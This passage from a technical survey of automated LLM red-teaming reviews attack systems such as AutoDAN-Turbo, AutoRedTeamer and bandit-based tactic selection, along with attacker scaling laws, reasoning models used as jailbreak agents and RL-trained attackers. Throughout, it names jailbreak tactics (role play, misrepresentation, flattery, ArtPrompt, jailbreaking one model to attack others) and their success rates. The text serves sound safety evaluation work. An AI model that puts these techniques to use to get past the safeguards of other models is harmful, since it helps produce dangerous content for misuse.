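Suppose in the shop example, posing as an employee with a failing code raises the score from 2 to 8. The program stores the pose and its gain of 6 under the chatbot's earlier refusal, which offered help with codes that fail at the checkout. Later, a bank's chatbot refuses to reveal a customer's address but offers to help with out-of-date addresses. The two refusals have similar meanings, so the program retrieves the pose. Because the pose's gain is above 5, the attacker uses it in the next prompt. The first prompt for any objective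 cannot use the library because there is no reply to look up yet.

The scorer's mistakes can enter the library. If it wrongly gives a harmless reply a high score, the summarizer will describe a strategy that never worked, and the attacker may use it on many later objectives. These experiments used Gemma-7B, a small model, as the scorer. The final success rates came from the *HarmBench* classifier, so these errors would have lowered the reported rates by misdirecting the search, without directly adding false successes.

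### AutoDAN-Turbo's results

With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, *AutoDAN-Turbo* succeeded on an average of 57.7% of *HarmBench*'s 400 text behaviours across eight targets. Rainbow Teaming averaged 33.1%, TAP 26.0% and PAIR 22.8%. *AutoDAN-Turbo*'s success rate ranged from 34.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.5% on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

However, AutoDAN-Turbo had already made five passes over the same 400 behaviours to extend its library before the scored pass, despite *HarmBench*'s rule against tuning on test behaviours. Giving the baselines the same total number of iterations doesn't correct for this earlier exposure. The success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other data sets, though, so the strategies seem to be general rather than suited only to particular behaviours.

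The stored strategies also worked on other targets. With a library of 21 strategies, built using Llama-2-7B-Chat as both attacker and target, the same attacker had a success rate of 27.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 48.0% on Gemini Pro. Letting the library grow with each new pair of models raised success by at most five percentage points. A tester can therefore reuse an old library on a new target with little loss in success rate, if the new target is not much harder.

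The method failed on the best-defended models of the time. Against Claude 2.1, a version with Gemma-7B as the attacker succeeded on 1.6% of behaviours, while sending the requests undisguised succeeded on 2.0%. One likely reason is that the method builds its library from strategies that raise the score, so it has nothing to store if every attempt gets the same flat refusal.

People can also add strategies by hand. Adding seven strategies from research papers raised the success rate of the Llama 3 70B attacker on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5% to 93.4%. It is unclear whether they helped the Gemma attacker, because the paper gives its rate without them as 83.8% in one table and 73.8% in another. With them, the rate was 74.4% or 81.9%, depending on when they were added, which is an improvement only if the 73.8% figure is correct.

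Once the library was built, successful attacks took an average of 6.7 queries, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP under the same limit of 150. These averages exclude failed attacks and the work of building the library, which was substantial.

### AutoRedTeamer: attacks taken from the research literature

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of that cost by taking attacks from published research. The system has two agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps.

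The first agent builds the library. It searches Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for recent jailbreak research and scores each paper for novelty and reported performance. It then proposes attacks, some taken directly from one paper and others combining ideas from several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes each attack as a Python program that transforms a request. The agent tests the program on a sample of *HarmBench* behaviours and revises it if it succeeds on fewer than 30% of them. The library started with PAIR and three attacks written or designed by people, and the agent added others, such as rewriting a request in the past tense or wrapping it in obscure cultural references.

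The second agent chooses which attacks to apply to each objective, often several in succession. Its memory contains earlier objectives and the attacks used on them, the sequence tried so far on the current objective, and a running record of each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses. It also records success rates for combinations of attacks. Unlike AutoDAN-Turbo's library, this one can hold any procedure a program can carry out, including a whole PAIR run.

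The main test used 240 *HarmBench* behaviours. The table gives the share of these behaviours achieved and, in brackets, the number of model calls per behaviour, including calls to the attacker and the evaluator. The Pliny prompt is a single jailbreak prompt by a well-known human jailbreaker, and AutoRedTeamer's library includes it.

| Method | Calls to build the library | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
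|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny prompt | none | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |
| PAIR | none | 60% (26) | 53% (27) | 81% (25) | 4% (25) |
| TAP | none | 60% (762) | 66% (683) | 88% (632) | 5% (723) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60,000 | 67% (8) | 76% (6) | 96% (3) | 2% (258) |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 82% (14) | 69% (16) | 96% (9) | 28% (12) |

AutoRedTeamer's largest relative advantage was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, although the paper describes AutoRedTeamer's success rate as higher for all four models. PAIR scored 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AutoRedTeamer paper, but Xu and colleagues reported 38% for PAIR on a model of the same name, so RedAgent's 74% and AutoRedTeamer's 28% can't be used to rank the two systems.

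A tester can use these counts to work out how many behaviours must be tested before a library saves as many calls as it took to build. On Llama 3.1 70B, AutoDAN-Turbo used 18 fewer calls per behaviour than PAIR, so it would take about 3,300 behaviours to recover the 60,000 calls. Compared with TAP, it would take about 80. AutoRedTeamer's 82 calls are recovered almost at once, but that count leaves out the work of the researchers who invented and tested the published attacks.

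### What AutoRedTeamer's memory adds

On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 69% to 43% when the second agent had to choose attacks without its memory, and to 12% when the program chose them at random. Both of these lower rates are below the 53% that PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, achieved alone. Combining unsuitable attacks can evidently make a prompt worse, for example by disguising the request so heavily that the target can no longer interpret it. Much of the memory's value may therefore come from helping the agent avoid bad combinations.

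Another result raises doubts about choosing attacks separately for each objective. Zhou and colleagues took the ten most successful combinations from the memory and ran each alone on *HarmBench* against Llama 3.1 70B. The best was the Pliny prompt with ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words as pictures made of text characters. It succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 82% for the full system. The search was useful for finding this pair, but a tester could then have applied the pair to every objective and done just as well. The comparison slightly favours the pair, because it was the best of ten on behaviours that the search had already covered.

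Removing the attacks that the first agent had added lowered the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B modestly, from 82% to 75%. The paper's text gives the full system's rate as 86%, which would make the drop 11 points instead of 7. The new attacks alone reached 78%, so the agent could build a good library without starting from human-designed attacks.

AutoRedTeamer can also start from the name of a risk category and write its own test cases. With Llama 3 8B as the target, these test cases succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. However, as in Rainbow Teaming, the system could replace test cases that didn't work.

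### Choosing combinations with a bandit

WildTeaming (2024) has a much larger library, with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics collected from the internet. It picks a request and one or more tactics at random and instructs an attacker model to combine them into a prompt. This produces varied attacks, but it doesn't use the results to choose the next combination. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, Capital One, 2026) replaces the random choice with one that learns from earlier results.

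There are more than eight trillion combinations of one request and two tactics, so no tester can try them all. Choosing which combinations to try is a bandit problem, as was GPTFuzzer's choice of which template to alter. Bandit problems are named after slot machines. A player repeatedly picks one of several machines, sees only that machine's payout, and tries to win as much as possible overall. In a contextual bandit, each option also has a description, so the player can estimate the payout of an untried option from the results of similar ones.

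Here, an option is a combination of a request and a tactic, its description is a pair of embeddings, and the payout is 1 if the evaluator accepts the attack and 0 otherwise. In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts the payout of each. The program then draws a score for every combination from a normal distribution:

$$\hat r\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\lambda\sum_i\frac{g_i^2}{U_i}$$

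The program sends the attacker the highest-scoring combination. This rule is called Thompson sampling. The mean $\mu$ is the network's prediction, and $g_i$ measures how strongly that prediction depends on weight $i$. Each $U_i$ starts at $\lambda$ and grows by $g_i^2$ whenever the program picks a combination, so the uncertainty $\sigma$ shrinks for combinations similar to those already tried.

To illustrate one update, suppose there are only two tactics, role play and appeals to authority, with one weight each, so that $g$ is 1 for the tactic in use and 0 for the other. Let $\lambda=1$. The program predicts a reward of 0.30 for role play, which it has tried 24 times, so $U=1+24=25$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{1/25}=0.20$. It predicts 0.20 for appeals to authority, which it has tried 3 times, so $U=4$ and $\sigma=0.50$.

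Say the random draws are 0.40 for role play and 0.70 for authority. The program picks authority, although its predicted reward is lower. This would happen in about 43% of such draws, because the prediction for authority is so uncertain. If the attack succeeds, the prediction moves towards 1. With a step size of 0.1, it becomes $0.20+0.1\times(1-0.20)=0.28$. If the attack fails, it becomes $0.20-0.1\times0.20=0.18$. Either way, $U$ rises to 5 and $\sigma$ falls to 0.45. The real network uses a smaller step and learns from its whole history of trials. It also shares its weights across all combinations, so one result changes the predictions for every similar request and tactic.

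The constant $\lambda$ controls how soon the program settles on particular tactics. If $\lambda=1$, one trial of a new tactic in the miniature version reduces $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 0.5. If $\lambda=0.01$, one trial reduces it to about 0.01, and the program almost always follows its prediction from then on. Zymet and colleagues tested a "subtle" bandit with $\lambda=1$ and an "aggressive" one with $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.01.

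### Results over 10,000 trials

Each method made 10,000 attempts on each target, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard 2 as the evaluator. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of different requests among the successes.

| Target | WildTeaming | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
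| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

The aggressive bandit more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on every target and raised it fivefold on Llama 3 70B. The subtle bandit's gains ranged from 35% to 77%. Llama Guard 2 both supplied the rewards and judged which attacks succeeded, so some of the improvement may come from finding combinations whose replies Llama Guard 2 misjudges.

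The trained bandit also worked on other targets, especially when it moved from a hard target to an easy one. An aggressive bandit trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded in 55.5% of attempts on Mistral-7B without further training, nearly matching the one trained on Mistral-7B. The aggressive bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B, well below the 45.0% for the one trained on that model but still almost three times WildTeaming's rate.

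Zymet and colleagues also report success on 100% of *HarmBench* behaviours with Mistral-7B and 93.4% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. These figures are much weaker evidence because the bandit had already trained on the target for 10,000 trials and then had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour. The scores for the other methods also come from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, not from new runs with the same attacker.

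The two systems also used the *HarmBench* classifier differently. AutoDAN-Turbo stopped searching when its own scorer gave a high enough score, and used the classifier for the final metric. In the bandit's test, the classifier checked every attempt and the search ended at the first one it labelled a success, so it had up to 150 chances per behaviour to record a false success.

The *HarmBench* results don't include WildTeaming, so they lack a more useful comparison, with random tactics. If each attempt had an 8.8% chance of success, 150 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. Real behaviours vary in difficulty, so random choice would probably not reach 100%, but it might come close enough to leave the bandit with little advantage on this measure.

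### What each system stores

| System | What it keeps | How it selects from the store | Where the strategies come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedAgent | Descriptions of strategies and tagged records of successes | The planner reads all the entries | Papers and online prompts, then its own successes |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Descriptions of strategies with examples and score gains | Similarity to the target's latest reply | Its own attempts, plus any that people add |
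| AutoRedTeamer | Attack programs and their success rates, alone and combined | An agent reads the statistics and similar past cases | Papers, and new combinations of published ideas |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | The weights of a small network, alongside a fixed collection of requests and tactics | Predicted payout plus random variation | The internet |

A developer can learn more from written strategies than from the bandit's weights, because a written strategy describes the kind of argument that works on the target, which helps in deciding what to fix. The weights aren't readable, though Zymet and colleagues could still group the bandit's successful requests into 14 topics and its tactics into nine families. None of these systems changes the attacker model itself, so if the developer fixes a weakness, the tester can delete or update the relevant entries without retraining the attacker.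 Until then, the old success rates will keep leading the attacker to try attacks that no longer work.

### Whether memory narrows the range of attacks

A program that favours strategies that have worked will use them more often, collect more successes with them and favour them even more. Misrepresentation accounted for 58.7% of RedAgent's effective strategies on GPT-4 Turbo and 37.2% on Gemini Pro. These figures don't prove that the memory caused this concentration, because misrepresentation may be the best strategy for those models.

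The bandit experiments are better evidence, since only the selection rule differed. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive bandit had about five times as many successes as WildTeaming but succeeded on only 22% more requests, averaging four successes on each. The subtle bandit had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one, but they covered 26% more requests, and its attacks were no more alike than WildTeaming's. The subtle bandit is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants to know how many different requests can get through.

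Narrowing affected the requests more than the tactics. Against Mistral-7B, the aggressive bandit used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, nearly as many as random choice. Giving it three tactics per prompt instead of one spread its successes over more requests. On Llama 3.3 70B, successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests rose from 1,900 to 2,725.

A library can also stop growing while many strategies remain undiscovered. In one *AutoDAN-Turbo* experiment, the program ran for 3,000 iterations without producing a new strategy. After people added seven strategies from research papers, the libraries grew by 12 to 14 entries, so the attacker must have developed several more from those seven.

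## How the choice of attacker model changes the result (2025 to 2026)

A low attack success rate can mean that the target is robust or that the attacker is weak. The choice of attacker model can make a large difference, as Morasso and colleagues' TAP runs with five attackers showed. Testing with only the weakest of the five would have made the target look much safer.

### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) studied whether the capability gap between attacker and target predicts the outcome. The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs from many model families and sizes. The attackers used methods that imitate human red teamers.

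Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, but that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers also did better if they had high scores on the social-science sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. From these trends, they derived a "jailbreaking scaling law" that predicts how often an attack will succeed.

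A logistic curve has the right general shape to illustrate such a law. Let $a$ and $t$ be the shares of exam questions that the attacker and the target answer correctly. The capability gap $\delta$ and the predicted success rate are then

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},\qquad \text{success}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\delta}}$$

The constant $k$ determines how steeply the success rate changes with the gap. This example uses invented numbers, with $k=2$ and an attacker that scores 60% on the exam. Against a target that scores 40%, the gap is 0.81 and the predicted success rate is 84%. Against a target that also scores 60%, the gap is zero and the prediction is 50%. Against one that scores 80%, the gap is −0.98 and the prediction is 12%. The attacker is the same in all three cases, so the 12% may be a poor guide to how the target would fare against a stronger one.

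People's abilities stay roughly constant while models improve, so the law predicts that human red teamers will gradually become less effective. Panfilov and colleagues warn that traditional prompt engineering may stop working once targets become more capable than the people who test them.

For a model already in use, the gap instead moves in the attacker's favor. If the model's exam score stays at 60% while the best available attacker's score rises from 60% to 80%, the predicted success rate in the example rises from 50% to 88%. A developer would therefore need to repeat old tests with new attackers even if the target had not changed.

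### How far the curve can be extended

The number of pairs overstates the breadth of the evidence. If 23 models each attacked all 23, there would be 529 pairs, but the results would still depend on the peculiarities of those 23 models. Predictions about human red teamers extrapolate even further, since a curve fitted to language models may not apply to people with the same exam score.

The exam also becomes a poor measure as scores approach 100%. In the example, a target that improves from 90% to 95% changes the gap by 0.75, about as much as one that improves from 50% to 68%. Against an attacker that scores 90%, the improvement from 90% to 95% would lower the predicted success rate from 50% to 18%. But that improvement depends on only 5% of the questions, and a few faulty questions could account for much of it.

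In other experiments, some attackers did better than their general capability would suggest. Vicuna beat GPT-3.5 as the attacker in PAIR, and Granite 3.3 8B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in TAP. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes one-billion-parameter attackers that were trained with reinforcement learning and then jailbroke much larger models, so training for the task can evidently make up for a large gap in size.

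The law is therefore most useful as a warning that a low success rate may be misleading when the attacker is less capable than the target. It does not give testers good reason to trust a precise forecast for a pair of models outside the original data.

The correlation with social-science scores is only weak evidence that attackers rely on an understanding of people and persuasion, because models that do well in one part of an exam tend to do well in the others. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities.

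### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An attacker could use it to plan a conversation without the target seeing the plan. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers, without a planner, verifier or search program. Each attacker received an objective and a list of persuasion techniques in its system prompt, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target.

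The experiment covered nine targets and 70 harmful requests in seven categories, for a total of 2,520 conversations. Each attacker received 6,300 replies. Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) graded every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. A request counted as a success if all three judges gave the same reply a 5.

| Attacker | Requests with a success on at least one target | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
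|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (13%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. It counts a request as a success if any of the four attackers succeeded with any of the nine targets, so 97% is not the chance that one attacker breaks one target. Each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. If all 36 had the same independent chance of success, 9.4% per conversation would be enough to produce the overall rate, though the true average may well be higher.

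The rates for individual targets are more informative, though each combines all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one top-graded reply for 90% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B for 71% each, GPT-4o for 61%, o4-mini for 34%, Llama 3.1 70B for 33% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 3%. These seven rates average 52%. Newer models have since replaced these targets, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

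The capability gap does not explain the differences between targets well. Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks much better than DeepSeek-V3, which is the stronger model on most standard tests. The differences presumably depend more on how each company trained its model to refuse. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in 50% of its replies and DeepSeek-V3 in 4%.

Hagendorff and colleagues also sent each request directly to the targets. The success rate was again highest against DeepSeek-V3, but it was only 4.3% (three of the 70 requests). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion, because a target had one chance to fail on a direct request and 40 in the conversations. However, a model that refuses a direct request once will usually refuse it again, so the conversations probably explain most of the difference in success rates.

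Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score on the direct requests, although this was only 0.46 out of 5. Testing with direct requests alone would therefore have missed its main strength, resistance to persuasion over several turns.

The attackers used flattery or built rapport in 85% of cases, presented the request as education or research in 69% and used a hypothetical situation in 66%. The system prompt had suggested all three techniques, and Hagendorff and colleagues found little creativity beyond its list. The researchers had also refined that prompt through extensive pretesting, so the attacks relied more on human effort than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests.

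### Whether reasoning made the difference

Hagendorff and colleagues tested the value of reasoning by giving the same system prompt to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3 attacked the nine targets with a random sample of the requests, and only four of the 900 replies received the top grade. They conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

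The four successes are a share of replies, whereas the rates for the reasoning models are shares of requests. With nine targets and ten turns, 900 replies cover ten requests, so the four top-graded replies could have come from up to four requests, or 40%. There is still a drop when both are measured as shares of replies. In the main experiment, the share of top-graded replies ranged from 2.3% for drug-related requests to 7.9% for cybercrime, compared with 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

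However, DeepSeek-V3, the one non-reasoning attacker, had an average harm score of 0.89, higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, so reasoning did not guarantee a strong attack. One non-reasoning model is also too few to show that reasoning is necessary, particularly since GPT-4 and other non-reasoning models had high success rates in Crescendo and X-Teaming, which gave them more elaborate instructions and feedback. Perhaps a reasoning model can do some of the planning that those systems had to organize for their attackers.

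In another experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety instruction to every message that the targets received and had DeepSeek-R1 attack them with ten of the requests. DeepSeek-R1's average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86, and five of the 900 replies received the top grade. These results are almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's against targets without the instruction. Using a weaker attacker therefore lowered the scores about as much as adding the defence, so a weak attacker can easily be mistaken for a strong defence.

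### When the attacker refuses

Developers train models to decline harmful tasks, which often include writing jailbreaks. An attacker model may therefore refuse, and the program in the general loop will send its refusal to the target as if it were an attack. In the shop example, the attacker might write that it cannot help trick a chatbot into revealing a staff code. The chatbot will probably agree, and the evaluator will return 0. The loop then records a successful defence, although there was no attack.

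If the attacker refuses a share $u$ of its attempts and the rest succeed at a rate $s$, the reported success rate is $(1-u)s$. If an attacker refuses 40% of its attempts and succeeds in half of the rest, the reported rate is 30% instead of 50%. A program should therefore detect attacker refusals and count them separately. Leaving them out can also mislead, because an attacker is more likely to refuse the most harmful objectives, and the remaining attempts may be poor evidence of how the target handles those objectives.

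An attacker model can start refusing partway through a conversation. DeepSeek-R1 often recognized that its jailbreak had worked, cited ethical concerns and withdrew. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually thanked the target and stopped asking. Both behaviors lower the average harm score over ten turns and may hide how much more the target would have revealed, though they don't remove successes the judges have already recorded. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which helps explain why it had the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on more requests.

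Qwen3 235B failed in less obvious ways. It often told the target which tactics it planned to use, despite an instruction not to. Sometimes it confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. If Qwen3 had been the only attacker, the nine targets together would have failed on only nine of the 70 requests. The model fine-tuned to attack in *ADVERSA* also refused in several rounds, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent refusals.

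The simplest option is a model with fewer restrictions, usually one with open weights. Hagendorff and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 for their control experiment partly because its weak safety training made it less likely to refuse. An open model runs on the tester's own hardware and stays the same from one test to the next. However, it may succeed less often if it is less capable than the target.

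A tester can also fine-tune a model to write attacks. This takes training data and computing power, and it may harm the model's other abilities. The tester must then keep the fine-tuned model secure, because anyone who obtains it can use it to generate attacks.

Developers can also use internal versions of their own models with little or no refusal training as the attacker, much as Meta did for GOAT. Outside researchers usually can't repeat such a test without the developer's permission to use the model.

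In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a person first jailbroke a safety-trained model so that it would agree to attack other models or a copy of itself. The attacker then improved by learning from its earlier failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the best attackers, with success rates of 93% and 91% against GPT-4o on *HarmBench*. Both models therefore had considerable attacking skill that they normally refuse to use. This approach needs a skilled person at the start, and a model update may undo the work.

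### Fixed and adaptive tests of defences

A static test of a defence uses a fixed set of attack prompts, often ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses information about how the defence works to adjust its method. The difference matters because a developer can, even unintentionally, build a defence that stops the known prompts and little else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original evaluations, which used fixed or weak attacks, had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

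A loop can react to every reply and still be a weak test of a defence. Nasr and colleagues criticize defence papers that run standard attacks such as GCG or TAP with small budgets and without adapting them to the defence. Hagendorff and colleagues' test of the fixed safety instruction has a similar limitation. DeepSeek-R1 could respond to refusals within its ten turns, but a serious attacker who knew about the instruction would also revise the system prompt and try again.

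Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, following the usual practice in security research of assuming a well-resourced attacker who knows the system's design. They also chose the attack most likely to work on each defence. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not what resources an ordinary attacker would need to break them. They still see some value in filters that stop only unsophisticated attacks. Because they tested the defences on different tasks, their figures can't be used to rank them.

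One verified success in a red-teaming test proves that an attack exists, whereas a failed search shows only that this attacker didn't find one within its budget. Nasr and colleagues say that an experiment can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust. Testers can make a failed search more informative by using stronger attackers, giving them details of the defence and allowing more attempts.

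### People compared with automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. The participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants had only limited information about the systems and received limited feedback from them.

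"Collectively" here means that a scenario counted as a human success if anyone in a large group broke it, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. A fair comparison of efficiency would also have to count the hours people spent and the cost of the computing. But a developer who wants to know whether a public system can be broken should care about the group's best result, because a public system will face a large crowd.

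The result also seems to conflict with the prediction that human red teamers will lose effectiveness as models improve. Both could be right, since the competition tested 2025 systems and the prediction concerns future ones. Human red teamers can also use models to draft and vary their attacks, so their abilities may improve too. The scaling law compares one attacker with one target and does not cover a person working with several models.

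In research on image classifiers, simple algorithms found attacks much more reliably than people did. Nasr and colleagues argue that attacking language models is closer to ordinary computer security, where experts use automated tools but still find most new kinds of attack themselves. A program can search for variations on an idea far faster than a person, but a person may need to supply the idea. AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and RedAgent fit this pattern, since all three started from jailbreaks or strategies that people had already devised.

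People are also useful for checking results. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring system. A person reading the transcript would also notice at once if the attacker model had refused to attack and the program had counted that refusal as a successful defence.

Besides cost, the main disadvantage of human attackers is that they vary in skill, so a second group may not reproduce the first group's result. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of their defences, that academics spend some time trying to break their own defences before publishing, and that researchers make defences easy for outsiders to try. A group with an automated loop could add human testing cheaply by having a person take the attacker's place for the objectives on which the loop has failed.

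## Training the attacker on the evaluator's scores, from MART to GPT-Red (2023 to 2026)

PAIR, TAP and the systems with strategy libraries improve their attacks without changing the attacker model, storing what they learn in a prompt, a written library or a small separate network. Training instead uses the evaluator's scores to change the attacker's weights, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of attack that worked. Perez and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning in 2022, but their attacker kept using the word "invisible". Later researchers have tried to remove the repetition while keeping the high success rate, and some train the target at the same time.

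### The objective and why it favours a single attack

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual training objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)-\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker, $z$ is the instruction it receives, and $y$ is the target's reply to the attacker's prompt. The evaluator's score, $R(y)$, is the reward. The second term is the penalty Perez and colleagues used for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

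Suppose an attacker can use only three attacks. Role play earns an average reward of 0.9, an appeal to authority 0.8 and a plain request 0.1. At the start it uses each a third of the time, for an average of 0.6. Without the penalty, the best policy is to use role play every time, for an average of 0.9. Splitting attempts equally between role play and the appeal to authority would lower the average to 0.85, so maximizing reward means dropping the appeal to authority, even though it exposes a second weakness.

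With the penalty, the best policy gives each attack a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Role play | Authority | Plain request | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.02% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 42.5% | 38.4% | 19.1% | 0.71 |

A strong penalty preserves variety, but it also preserves attacks that rarely work. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off, and no value of $\beta$ they tried gave attacks that were both varied and effective. Raising the temperature, which makes the attacker's word choices more random, increased variety, but not by enough.

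### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues added three terms to the reward so that an attack earns less each time the attacker repeats it. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The other two terms compare each new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written during training, and lower the reward when they share runs of words or have similar meanings. In the example, if repetition lowers the total reward for role play from 0.9 to 0.6, the appeal to authority becomes the better choice at 0.8. Once repetition has lowered the reward for that too, the attacker does best by finding a third approach.

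The attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. When the target was another copy of GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the novelty terms made the attacks more varied without making them less effective. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, they also raised the share of toxic replies, presumably because those targets had fewer easy weaknesses, so a wider search helped more. The entropy bonus alone did not reduce the overlap in wording between attacks. Randomness can produce the same few attacks in a different order, whereas the other two terms depend on what the attacker has already tried.

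The small attacker also found 196 prompts to which Llama-2-7B-Chat gave replies that the classifier rated toxic. Hong and colleagues count these as successes against a model that had produced no toxic replies in a standard test. But the four examples they print in the main text are odd rather than harmful. The classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a polite reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor. At least some of the 196 were therefore classifier errors. Rewarding novelty may help an attacker find such errors, because it encourages the attacker to try any new way of getting a high score.

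### Separating the goal from the attack

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) divides the problem in two. A language model first writes a long, varied list of goals, which is easy because the goals don't have to work as attacks. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives.

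Each goal has its own criterion. If the goal is to make a model urge the user to exercise, the evaluator is a language model prompted with the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". An attack that works only for some other goal doesn't meet this criterion. Separate criteria also make the method suitable for prompt injection, where a single classifier is little use because a reply that suits one user's request may be evidence of an injection in response to another.

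The attacker could still use one style for every goal, such as asking for a satirical article each time. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it write five attacks in a row on the same goal and rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts. To compare style instead of subject matter, they removed from each attack's embedding the part that lay in the directions along which the goals varied. They also rewarded the attacker for staying close to an example attack, and they penalized length because it had learned to look original by padding its prompts.

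They multiplied these rewards instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for each, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. Multiplying therefore favours the balanced attack and stops the attacker from optimising for only one aim.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, now obsolete, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. The table shows the jailbreak results, averaged over ten attacks per goal and three training runs for each trained attacker. Success is the share of attacks that produced a reply flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

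| Attacker | Success | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards, after Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attacks in a row | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

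Ordinary reinforcement learning produced attacks with almost no variety. The new methods kept most of its success rate and produced attacks that were several times as varied, but training was unstable. With novelty rewards, the success rate had a spread of 42 percentage points across three runs.

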